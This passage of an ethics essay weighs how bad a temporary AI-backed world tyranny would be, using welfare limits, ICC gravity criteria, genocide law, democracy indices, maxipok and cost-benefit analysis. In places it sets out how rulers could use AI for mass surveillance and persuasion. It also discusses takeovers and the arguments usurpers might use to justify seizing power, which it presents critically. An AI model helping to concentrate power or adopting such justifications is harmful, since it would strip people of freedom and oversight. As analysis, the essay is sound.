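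But the regime reaches the limit at the end of its first century. After that, further oppression makes the outcome no worse, and welfare will reach its own limit anyway after the regime falls. Rebels who brought down the regime in its second century would therefore achieve nothing of value, and the person born in its third century could suffer any degree of oppression without making the world worse. A gradual limit, on which each century counts half as much as the one before, avoids complete indifference, but the tenth century would still count for less than a five-hundredth of the first. If the limit were higher, the same problem would arise for a longer tyranny.

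Past oppression is also a problem for limits. If a hundred billion people have lived for an average of about thirty years, and a third of those years passed under some serious oppression, the total has already reached the 100-point limit and the takeover would add nothing. Defenders of limits could count only future oppression, but they would have to explain why people oppressed in the past should not affect the total when the regime's own earlier victims do.

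It also matters what the limit applies to. On Thomas Hurka's variable value theory, extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population is large enough, this theory comes to agree with the same additive theory as average utilitarianism does, because extra lives then add almost nothing and the theory works like an average.

### Duties to living people

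Pluralists can also treat justice as something people owe one another, separate from how good the outcome is. A government may owe its citizens protection from a takeover, just as a doctor owes care to her own patients, even if strangers would benefit more from the same effort. Adding future people, however many, does not cancel this duty just by making the future more valuable. The duty goes beyond the limits that rights place on action, because it requires the government to use resources to protect its citizens.

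Many political philosophers assume that justice is the first virtue of institutions and comes before beneficence, or doing good. In *Social Beneficence*, Jacob Barrett argues that they usually adopt this view as a starting point for their method rather than derive it from a moral or political theory. If he is right, a critic cannot simply assume that a government must protect its living citizens before it helps the far future. But his argument does not show that this duty is weak, and many people would find it harder to give up than any theory of how to add up welfare.

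Duties of this kind give less guidance to people with no special tie to the victims, such as a charity choosing between projects in distant countries. They also do little, at the time of the takeover, for people not yet born. Someone born in the regime's third century has a claim on any contemporary who could help, but by then the people who could most easily have stopped the regime are long dead.

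## Measuring the harm to the people who live under AI-backed rule

A government that owes its citizens protection from a takeover still has to judge how much the takeover would harm them. The share-of-potential measure is little help because its result changes with the number of people who live after the regime has fallen. An absolute measure would leave those people out and depend on how many people live under the regime, how badly each fares, how long the regime lasts, and what chance its subjects have of getting out.

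There is no agreed way to combine these harms into one figure. Researchers, prosecutors and judges have developed ways of sorting disasters and crimes by seriousness, but for other purposes.

### Deaths and dollars

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, but the term generally refers to events that could seriously damage human well-being across the world. A world tyranny would clearly qualify. Some writers use narrower, numerical thresholds. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed counting a disaster as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion dollars in damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population.

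Ten million deaths is an absolute threshold, and 10% is relative to the number of people alive at the time. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of humanity, on the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. All of these estimates exceed ten million deaths but fall short of 10%. In a world of ten billion, a catastrophe would have to kill a billion people to reach 10%.

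Neither threshold is much use for measuring oppression. Suppose the thousand-year regime keeps a hundred million people in prison and rules everyone else by fear, but kills only 5,000 people a year. By the time it falls, it will have killed five million people, half the absolute threshold. It might meet the dollar threshold if it ruined the economy, but not if its AI systems made everyone richer. And because neither threshold has a time limit, a regime that killed 10,000 people a year would eventually meet the absolute threshold of ten million deaths, even though it killed only one in a million of its subjects each year, far below today's murder rate.

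Thresholds of this kind are also of little use for judging regimes that rule one country. 80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do. Between 1975 and 1979 they murdered a quarter of all Cambodians, around two million of roughly eight million people. Even if they had killed everyone in the country, the death toll would not have reached ten million. It is reasonable not to call this a global catastrophe, but then a threshold for global catastrophes can't measure how bad it is to live under a particular regime.

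### How prosecutors judge gravity

The International Criminal Court faces far more crimes than it can try, so its prosecutor has to choose among them. In a 2016 policy paper, the prosecutor's office said it weighs the gravity of crimes by their scale, nature, manner and impact. Scale includes the number of direct and indirect victims, the bodily and psychological harm to them and their families, and how widely the crimes spread in space and time. Nature is the kind of act, such as killing, rape or persecution. Manner is how the perpetrators committed the crimes, such as whether they followed an organised policy, abused official power or were particularly cruel. Impact covers the terror that follows the crimes and the damage to the affected communities.

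These criteria come much closer to an absolute measure of harm. A crime can be grave even if nobody dies, and the prosecutors do not divide the number of victims by anything. When they assess scale, they can consider short bursts of violence as well as "low intensity of crimes over an extended period", which fairly describes a long, steady tyranny.

The office attaches no numbers to the criteria, however, and the weight of each depends on the facts of the case. Two prosecutors could therefore rank the same two regimes differently without either misreading the paper. The law professor Kai Ambos, in *Introductory Note to Office of the Prosecutor*, calls the paper an important step forward but thinks that abstract criteria can never settle the choice precisely. He has the impression that practical matters such as the quality of the evidence count for more than comparisons of gravity when the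 office decides which cases to take up first. The office also tries to bring charges that represent the main kinds of harm in a situation, rather than simply covering as many victims as possible.

A more serious limit for judging AI-backed rule is that the criteria apply only to crimes within the court's jurisdiction. A regime that watches everybody and arrests almost nobody may have committed few crimes that prosecutors can charge.

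### The "substantial part" test

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Courts have held that the part must be substantial, and they consider both its absolute size and its size relative to the whole group. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied this rule to Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia where Bosnian Serb forces murdered between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men in July 1995.

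In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004), the appeal judges held that one should consider the number of people targeted both in absolute terms and relative to the whole group. The roughly 40,000 Bosnian Muslims in Srebrenica were a small percentage of those in the country, but the judges still found them a substantial part of the group. The town was strategically vital to both sides. The United Nations had also declared it a safe area, so its destruction would show all Bosnian Muslims how defenceless they were. The forces that took Srebrenica also had no authority over Muslims elsewhere.

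The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the tribunal's remaining work, later reached the opposite result in a case involving more people. Its digest of rulings, *Substantial part of targeted group*, quotes the 2021 appeal judgment on Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander. The communities at issue had 128,443 members, about 6.7% of the 1.9 million Bosnian Muslims, compared with about 2% for the Muslims of Srebrenica. The appeal judges ruled that a trial court could reasonably regard these communities as "a relatively small part" of the group, and their destruction as not enough to affect the group's survival.

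So a part three times as large as another, in both number and share, can fail a test that the smaller one passes. That would be very strange if the test measured how much people suffered, but the judges were deciding whether the perpetrators meant to destroy a group, so they looked at its survival as a group.

Judges' concern with survival has something in common with the definitions of existential catastrophe, but it differs in two ways. First, a massacre that fails the test for genocide can still be murder or persecution, and the ICTY trial judges had convicted Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, of both as well as genocide. The law therefore keeps a relative test for one especially grave label without making other crimes seem minor. Second, judges compare the victims with the group's living members, not with all the descendants it might ever have. By that comparison, as by Pinker's, the thousand-year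 regime oppresses all of humanity.

Genocide law would still not cover much of what a regime might do, because it applies only to the physical or biological destruction of a group. Rulers who abolished a people's language and religion but kept its members alive and healthy would not be guilty of genocide under the ICTY ruling.

| Test | What the victims are compared with | Does it cover oppression that kills few people? |
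|---|---|---|
| 10 million lives or $10 trillion | Nothing | Only if the economic loss is large enough |
| 10% of world population | Everyone alive at the time | No |
| Gravity criteria of the international prosecutor | Nothing | Yes, if the rulers commit crimes the court can try |
| "Substantial part" in genocide | Living members of the group, alongside the absolute number | Only if the rulers intend to destroy a group physically or biologically |

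### What rulers do with unchecked power

The Khmer Rouge killed about 7% of the population a year on average. At that rate a population halves in about ten years, so no regime could keep it up for a thousand years. If a world regime killed at the same rate for its first four years, it would kill 2.5 billion people. Assuming the victims had forty years left on average, they would lose 10^11 person-years. A thousand years in which everyone's life was 1% worse than a free life would add up to the same loss. Anyone who measures absolute harm by adding up years therefore has to decide how much a small loss matters when billions of people bear it for their whole lives.

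80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect the worst of rulers with AI. People who are willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers would face no consequences if they stopped caring about everybody else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a third reason in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the people who carry out an autocrat's orders often have limits to how inhumane they will be, and that a regime relying on AI systems would be free of those limits. If he is right, estimates based on past regimes may understate the harm.

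Amodei writes that the Chinese government has deployed AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-west of the country. The harm added by the technology is difficult to separate from what police and informers would have done without it. Still, the case shows that AI can help to oppress people long before it can replace an army or civil service.

He forecasts that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A personal AI agent that had known someone for years could shape all their opinions, and he thinks much more powerful versions of today's models could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. Brainwashing matters especially for measuring harm, because it would make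 people's own reports of how they are doing much less reliable.

### Counting people who live under autocracy

The number of people without democratic rights today is easier to find, though it depends on definitions. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 6 billion people, 74% of humanity, in autocracies at the end of 2025. About 2.3 billion of them live in closed autocracies such as China and North Korea, and 3.8 billion live in electoral autocracies such as India and Russia, whose elections fall well short of free and fair. Over the previous ten years, government censorship of the media grew substantially worse in 44 countries and torture in 33. Torture was among the twenty indicators that had worsened in the most countries for the first time.

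According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall, so classifying one country differently can change the world total by more than a billion. Nord and colleagues place thirteen democracies and eight autocracies in a "grey zone" close to the line between the two, and say that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

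A headcount also treats everyone on the same side of the line alike. Someone in India and someone in North Korea each count once as living in an autocracy, though their lives differ enormously. Nord and colleagues score each country's democracy from 0 to 1 and average the scores, weighted by population. That average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, back to its 1978 level. It takes some account of how undemocratic each country is, but the scores describe institutions rather than how well people live. The average is also a relative measure. The world now has almost twice as many people as in 1978, so about twice as many live at the same average level of democracy.

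None of these counts would help much in ranking two world regimes, because each would put ten billion people in or near the worst category whether the regime was brutal or mild.

### Abundance and security

80,000 Hours considers several reasons why life under AI-backed rule might be comfortable, but does not find them particularly compelling. The first is that AI could create so much wealth that most people would live better than the richest do today, if the rulers allowed it. The second is that rulers who were certain to keep power forever would have no rational motive to torture dissidents or restrict speech, because autocrats do these things partly to protect their position. 80,000 Hours notes, however, that spite and fanaticism would remain even if rulers were secure. The third is that the people who ended up in charge might want to improve the world, for instance if they had taken power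 reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

The point about security applies only to rulers who know that their regime is safe. A regime with a one in ten chance of collapse each century gives its rulers something to fear, and so a reason to crush opponents. Nord and colleagues report a growing use of torture against political opposition, which fits this pattern. If the argument is sound, a tyranny that will one day fall may be worse to live under than one that will never fall. Someone who compared only the share of the future that each regime destroys would miss this.

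The argument also leaves out how rulers become secure. They may have to kill or imprison a great many people during the takeover and the decades after it. It seems just as likely that rulers would never feel entirely safe, regardless of their AI systems' assessments.

80,000 Hours also lists losses that would remain under a kind ruler. Most people would have no political power, which some philosophers regard as bad in itself. Fewer values and ways of life would shape the future. There might also be less moral reflection, and the rulers could make their own blind spots permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians might have done if they had had the means. People living under the regime would suffer the loss of political power themselves, but if the rulers fail to discover some moral truth, most of the harm may fall on later generations and so belong mainly in an estimate of the future's value.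 An absolute measure would include only the losses that people living under the regime suffer themselves.

### Surveillance as a crime against humanity

Amodei argues that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. He also calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" for democracies. He is more hesitant to rule out autonomous weapons, because they have legitimate uses in defending countries such as Ukraine.

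This international taboo is only a proposal. The treaty that established the International Criminal Court lists murder, torture and persecution among crimes against humanity, but not surveillance or propaganda. If lawmakers adopted the proposal, prosecutors could apply their gravity criteria to a regime that hardly ever used violence. That would fill the largest gap in the existing tests, since such a regime would depend on surveillance and propaganda.

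Amodei bases the proposal partly on permanence. He says that certain uses of AI amount to an attempt to "permanently steal" people's freedom and impose a state they cannot escape. A regime that fell after a thousand years would not have stolen their freedom permanently, but its founders might have attempted to, and the attempt could be criminal even if it eventually failed. He also thinks it important to prevent a world in which several rival powers, none able to conquer the others, each repress their own people with AI. Such an arrangement could do as much absolute harm as a single world regime.

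Some of his recommendations, such as denying advanced chips to China, suit his company's interests. But he also names AI companies among the actors to worry about, because they could use their products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of people.

### A brutal regime and a mild one

Each of the two regimes below rules ten billion people at a time for a thousand years, so 135 billion people spend some or all of their lives under it. The figures for how badly people fare are invented to make the calculation possible.

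Under the brutal regime, one person in twenty suffers imprisonment or torture so severe that a year of it is as bad as a free year is good, so each such year is a loss of two free years. Everyone else lives in fear, and a year of their lives is worth half a free year. The average loss is then 57.5% of a free year per year lived. Under the mild regime, nobody is in prison for their opinions and everyone is well fed, but AI systems watch them all and they have no say in how they live. Suppose this makes each year 5% worse, so that a fully informed person would be indifferent between eighty years under the regime and seventy-six years of freedom.

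The chance of exit should be measured separately. Nobody can emigrate from a world regime, so a subject can get out only if it falls. In this example, the brutal regime has a one in ten chance of collapse each century, as before, and the mild one has a one in a hundred chance, because its subjects have less reason to rebel. Both fall after a thousand years, but their subjects have no way of knowing that they will.

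| | Brutal regime | Mild regime |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live under it | 135 billion | 135 billion |
| Duration | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Average loss for each year lived | 57.5% of a free year | 5% of a free year |
| Chance that it falls within a given 80 years | 8% | 0.8% |
| Total loss in free person-years | 5.75 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^11 |

The brutal regime does eleven and a half times as much total harm as the mild one. This does not depend on how long humanity survives, which is the main advantage of an absolute measure. The mild regime might kill nobody and so fall below both death thresholds, but it still does as much harm as the loss of about six billion eighty-year lives.

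Including the chance of exit can change the comparison a great deal. At these rates of collapse, the brutal regime would last a thousand years on average and the mild one ten thousand. The expected loss at the takeover is then 5.75 × 10^12 person-years for the brutal regime and 5 × 10^12 for the mild one. A regime that treats people better, and lasts longer as a result, may do almost as much total harm as a brutal one.

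Counting the low chance of exit again as part of each person's suffering would then be double counting, unless hopelessness is a harm in itself, which it may well be. A prisoner with a life sentence is usually worse off on any given day than one in an identical cell who expects to leave.

### The judgments behind the scores

Most of the figures in the table, most clearly the 5%, rest on choices that no data could settle. Many people who have lived in a democracy would give up more than four years of life to avoid permanent surveillance and powerlessness, and some would give up none. People born under the regime might say they had lost nothing, because they had never known anything else. If the rulers had used the kind of persuasion that Amodei fears, these people's answers would show only how well the persuasion had worked. But ignoring their answers and letting outsiders decide how bad their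 lives are would repeat, in a small way, what the regime does to them.

Abundance raises the question of whether benefits can cancel harms. If AI-made wealth improved each year of life by 10% and powerlessness made it 5% worse, the mild regime would do no net harm, and its score would be a gain of 5 × 10^11 person-years. That seems like the wrong verdict on the regime, since a kidnapper does not undo a kidnapping by providing excellent meals. But someone choosing where to live would take the wealth into account. A measure of how well people fare would therefore subtract the gains from the harm, but the prosecutor's criteria would not, because they measure how gravely the rulers wrong people.

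Comparing the regimes with free life is also a choice. About three-quarters of humanity lives in autocracies today. If that would have stayed true without the takeover, and life in those countries is also 5% worse than free life on average, the mild regime adds harm only for the remaining quarter, and its score falls to about 1.3 × 10^11. Someone in a North Korean prison camp would be far better off under the mild regime. The choice of comparison matters little for the brutal regime, which is worse than most of the governments it would replace.

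Whom we count matters as much as how badly each person is harmed. Counting only people alive at the takeover, as narrow person-affecting views suggest, reduces both regimes' totals by 96% but leaves their ratio unchanged. People who disagree about whether to count future people can therefore still agree that the brutal regime is worse.

The totals also don't show how the harm falls on individuals. In the brutal regime, the people it imprisons or tortures account for only about 17% of the total loss, because nineteen times as many others live in fear. Anyone who thinks the torture is the worst thing about the regime will find that figure too low, and could give extra weight to the most severe suffering. But they would have to choose how much, and the comparison between the brutal regime and a milder one that lasts longer would depend on that choice.

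Adding up lost years while leaving out people who are never born also leads to the same odd result as wide person-affecting views. The mild regime's total is 5 × 10^11 person-years, more than the 4 × 10^11 that painless extinction would take from people alive at the takeover. Comfortable surveillance therefore counts as worse than the death of every living person, although each subject loses only four years.

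One way to avoid this is to report the number of people, the depth of harm, the duration and the chance of exit separately, much as prosecutors keep scale apart from nature and manner. If one regime were worse in every respect, it would be worse overall without any weighting. But while the brutal and mild regimes rule equally many people for equally long, the brutal one does far more harm to each person, and the mild one gives its subjects less chance of seeing it fall. Most people would say without hesitation that the brutal regime is worse, so they already give depth of harm much more weight than a small difference in the chance of exit. They may be less sure if the mild regime would last ten times as long.

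## Where the two measures lead to different choices

Before a takeover, judging a tyranny by its share of the future or by its absolute harm seldom leads to different choices, because nobody knows whether the regime will be temporary. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of a takeover from 1% to 0.9%, and the regime would have a 1% chance of being permanent and would otherwise fall after a thousand years. In expectation, the safeguard saves about a hundred-thousandth of the future on the billion-year estimate, and it prevents about 10^10 person-years of temporary tyranny, equivalent to 125 million lives of eighty years. Either figure would justify a great deal of effort.

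80,000 Hours puts "a fair bit of weight" on the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, so its case does not rest on figures like these. It finds its more specific arguments, about atrocities and lost futures, more brittle. Someone who shares the intuition would oppose a takeover even if both sums turned out small. But the intuition gives no way to decide how much else people should give up to prevent one.

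The two measures lead to different choices mainly when people have to weigh tyranny against extinction. Extinction destroys the whole future, but it kills only the people alive at the time.

### A tyranny that lowers the risk of extinction

Suppose a thousand-year tyranny, certain to fall and leave no trace, would make extinction slightly less likely. If life under the regime has no value, the tyranny destroys one millionth of the future's value. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore accept it if it cuts the chance of losing the future by more than one in a million. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9998% would justify a hundred billion lives under tyranny.

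The required cut depends on how bad the regime is and whose losses count. The table uses the two regimes described earlier, a mild one that makes each year of life 5% worse and a brutal one that makes it 57.5% worse. It assumes that extinction would come at once.

| Whose losses count | Mild regime | Brutal regime | Life has no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including people never born | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in a million |
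| Only people alive at the takeover | 5 percentage points | 57.5 points | 100 points |
| Everyone who lives under the regime, but nobody who is never born | No cut is enough | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |

Counting only people who actually live makes the bargain much harder to justify, but does not always rule it out. Someone who cared only about people alive today would accept the mild regime if it removed a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The last row does rule it out, but only on the assumption that comfortable surveillance is worse than the death of everyone alive.

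### Surveillance and dangerous inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a similar but less stark bargain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If only one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people, and he thinks civilisation could survive only with extremely reliable policing.

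Bostrom calls his example of such policing the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output. Since an invention might give only days of warning, governments might have to build the system beforehand and leave it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it. He writes that even if the project raised the overall risk of totalitarianism, "it might be worth accepting that risk" to protect civilisation.

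Bostrom is considering only a risk of tyranny here, and he declines to say whether the surveillance would be desirable overall. He says little about its drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known. He does warn that a world government could be a single point of failure, since a regime with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and starting with narrower measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA.

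His argument does not depend on the size of the future. He counts a disaster as devastating if it kills 15% of the world's people or more than halves world output for over a decade, a bar he deliberately sets below existential catastrophe. In a world of ten billion, a disaster that killed 15% would take 1.5 billion lives and about 6 × 10^10 person-years. A thousand years of the mild regime does about as much harm as eight of these disasters, and a thousand years of the brutal one about as much as 96. If the mild regime prevented one every century, it would avert more absolute harm than it caused. So people who reject the share-of-potential measure can still face a choice between surveillance and mass death.

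80,000 Hours considers a related claim, that concentrating power could reduce other risks from AI. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there would be no war between great powers, and terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and technical work could also manage these dangers, and that the struggle to become the sole power might make everyone more reckless. Some measures, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, would make takeovers by both people and AI less likely. 80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of concentrating power on other AI risks is unclear. If the struggle for power raised the risk of extinction, there would be no reduction in that risk to weigh against the tyranny.

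### If the regime might never fall

A longtermist can reply that nobody can guarantee a tyranny will end. If a supposedly temporary regime has a chance q of becoming permanent, its expected loss by the earlier formula is about q plus one in a million, and the regime must cut extinction risk by more than that to be worth accepting. The cut must be just over one percentage point if q is 1%, and about ten points if q is 10%. Ten points is the entire risk this century on the lower of the estimates Bostrom calls typical.

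There are reasons to think q would not be small. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a dictator who secures power for only ten years. He uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, during which he gains artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things people can do) and uses it to entrench himself indefinitely. Someone who agreed to the first ten years would have ended up with his indefinite rule.

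This reply is strong in practice, because nobody could show that q was below one in a million for a kind of regime that has never existed. But it protects the regime's subjects only while it is uncertain that the regime will end. If people could reduce q to one in a billion, the required cut would fall back to about one in a million. If humanity might also settle other galaxies, the required cut would fall almost to zero.

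A usurper can also use the same reply to justify taking power. Suppose that if this group does not take power, there is a 5% chance that a worse one will, and a 30% chance that its regime would be permanent. The chance of permanent tyranny is then 1.5% without the takeover and 1% with it, so the calculation favours taking power even if doing so doesn't reduce extinction risk. Bostrom reasons similarly when he suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis.

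Would-be rulers would also be making the estimates themselves. Singer warned that almost anything can seem justified if it improves humanity's odds of survival, and a ruler could justify seizing power just by choosing a low figure for q and a high one for the rival's chances. Even honest groups could go wrong, because of what Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse", in which an unwise act becomes likely if many people can each do it alone. If twenty groups could seize power and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should, there would be a 64% chance of at least one making that mistake.

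### Rights and moral uncertainty

People who think rights limit what anyone may do can reject the bargain without estimating q. But many of them accept that rights can give way when enough is at stake, so q may still matter to them. With a cut of one in a million, the rulers would almost certainly oppress a hundred billion people and prevent nothing, which is a weak justification for overriding anyone's rights. If the regime had a one in ten chance of saving humanity, more people would hesitate to reject the bargain. It is also less clear whether rights forbid acts that only make tyranny more likely, since most governments that improve their surveillance do that to some degree.

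Moral uncertainty gives longtermists another reason to refuse. Suppose someone is 99% confident that every future life counts, and 1% confident in the narrow person-affecting view, on which a thousand-year tyranny that removes all the value from life is as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as equally bad on both views, the tyranny is on average about 1% as bad as extinction. The required cut is then about one percentage point, the same as when q is 1%. On this method, a small doubt about longtermism gives the victims as much weight as a small chance of permanence does, and it would do so even if the regime were certain to fall.

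But another method is to count a lost person-year the same on both views. Extinction is then 25 million times worse on the first view than on the second, so the 1% doubt hardly matters and the required cut falls back to about one in a million. MacAskill and Assadi describe versions of both methods and say philosophers have not agreed on which is right, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. They note a problem with letting the theory with the largest stakes dominate, since someone can always propose a theory with larger stakes. That seems a good reason not to rely on the second method alone.

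### Shortening a regime that is certain to fall

The two measures can also conflict when a regime is already in power and will certainly fall after a thousand years. A group can either end it after five hundred years or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. On the billion-year estimate, that reduction in risk is worth as much as preventing all thousand years of the regime, so the group should choose it over ending the regime early.

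For the ten billion people alive at the time, the same cut saves ten thousand lives in expectation, or about 400,000 person-years. Ten billion people live that many person-years in 21 minutes. So if life under the regime has no value, someone who counted only these people should prefer ending the regime half an hour early to making the cut. Under the mild regime, where each year loses only 5% of its value, the regime would have to end seven hours early to match the cut.

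The earlier replies do not help here, because the regime has no chance of becoming permanent and the rescuers would violate nobody's rights by leaving it alone. Limited aggregation does favour the subjects, since each of them has far more at stake than any future person.

Longtermists can say that real rebels would never know the regime was certain to fall. A century of tyranny takes up one ten-millionth of the future. If the rulers have a one in a thousand chance each century of finding a way to stay in power forever, ending their rule a century early prevents an expected loss ten thousand times as large. Longtermists would then have strong reason to help the rebels, but they would have to withdraw their help if they learned that the regime could not last.

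### Maxipok and the case against it

Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb, to make an outcome without existential catastrophe as likely as possible, leads to even harsher choices than the expected-value calculation. Read literally, it would justify imposing a temporary tyranny for any cut in existential risk, even one in a trillion.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the long-term future matters enormously but denied that this singles out existential risk, because many other actions may also affect humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi develop the point. They split the value of an action x into two parts:

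(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which a person wastes their time or money. The first part is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of improving the future if there is no catastrophe. Someone following maxipok considers only the first.

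In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a free future is worth 1, preventing extinction adds 0.01 in expected value, while making the future worse subtracts 0.05. Under maxipok, the world should accept the government, even though this lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04.

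Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either very good or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. They examine three arguments for it. The first is that any decent civilisation will eventually converge on something near the best. They answer that an all-powerful dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. The second is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But badness seems to have no such limit, so terrible futures could still differ greatly from one another. The third is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others, so a future either achieves them or is worth very little. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space and use them well or badly, so the future's value could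 fall anywhere in between.

Commenters on the paper have defended maxipok in several ways. One defence is that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by how often it leads people to better choices than other rules would. Another is that the paper's precise version of maxipok may be stronger than anything Bostrom held. A third is that perhaps most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it less than a tenth as good, in which case they are existential catastrophes and maxipok already covers them. A fourth is that rival governments may find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, raised a problem for both sides: nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would make humanity safer, so a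 rule to reduce existential risk may not help anyone choose.

The objection that maxipok is only a rule of thumb seems fair, but the world government example still matters because safety and freedom might conflict under AI-backed rule. On the graded view that MacAskill and Assadi prefer, the quality of the future counts as well as humanity's survival, which helps people living under a permanent regime that is only moderately bad.

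Measuring tyranny as a share of the future gives much less weight to the victims of a tyranny that leaves no trace. Suppose the world government in the example fell after a thousand years and everything recovered. The damage would shrink from 5% of the future to 5% of a millionth, while the gain from preventing extinction would stay at 1%. The gain would then be 200,000 times the damage, so accepting the government would be worthwhile on this measure. MacAskill and Assadi reject the idea that everything short of extinction fades away in the long run, but the regime in this example fades away by assumption.

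They propose that people concerned with the long term focus on "grand challenges", meaning events surrounded by decisions that change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The thousand-year tyranny falls a factor of a thousand short of that. It would meet the threshold if q were above 0.1%, or if the regime left every later year a little more than 0.1% worse. On this view too, the tyranny becomes a priority because of what might follow it.

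### What present people would pay for

Governments could do a great deal to prevent catastrophes without choosing between the two measures. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of such a disaster at 17% over a century. This implies that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that the estimates are uncertain, especially for AI.

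They propose measures including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. American agencies value each life saved by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate they consider, it is $646 billion. About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if future generations count for nothing.

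The same method can give a rough value to preventing tyranny. Suppose a safeguard cut the chance of a world takeover ten years from now by 0.1 percentage points, and people would pay to avoid the regime in proportion to how much worse it made their lives. With the same $7 million value per life and 7% discount rate, the safeguard would be worth about $675 billion to Americans if the regime were brutal and $59 billion if it were mild. These figures exclude deaths and everyone outside the United States.

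Shulman and Thornley also think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". If failing to create future generations is an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. This could mean cutting pensions and medical care, or giving up useful technologies, and they think no democracy would keep such a policy. Accepting a thousand years of tyranny to reduce the risk by slightly more than one in a million is an extreme example of the same problem.

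They argue that governments would gain little safety by doing more than the benefits to people alive today would justify. Many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save present lives cheaply, and each further measure achieves less than the last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it destroys humanity's potential if it does. Safer research that halves the chance of spread cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. But if better monitoring has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen destroys humanity's potential, the same research cuts the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

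They therefore advise longtermists to commit, in politics, to what cost-benefit analysis supports, together with whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. Another is that people may fear what longtermists would do with power that is not fully accountable. Torres has a similar fear, and such a commitment would answer it better than an assurance that the calculations will never favour sacrifice.

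Cost-benefit analysis can also neglect the victims, however, because it discounts future benefits. At a discount rate of 7%, a benefit 250 years from now counts for about one part in 22 million of a benefit today, and at 3% for about one part in 1,600. Someone born in the regime's third century would benefit from safeguards that earlier people had bought for themselves, but would add almost nothing to the case for buying them. To make up some of the difference, Shulman and Thornley would also count citizens' moral concerns. They calculate that if Americans were willing to give an average of five dollars a year each to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on this.
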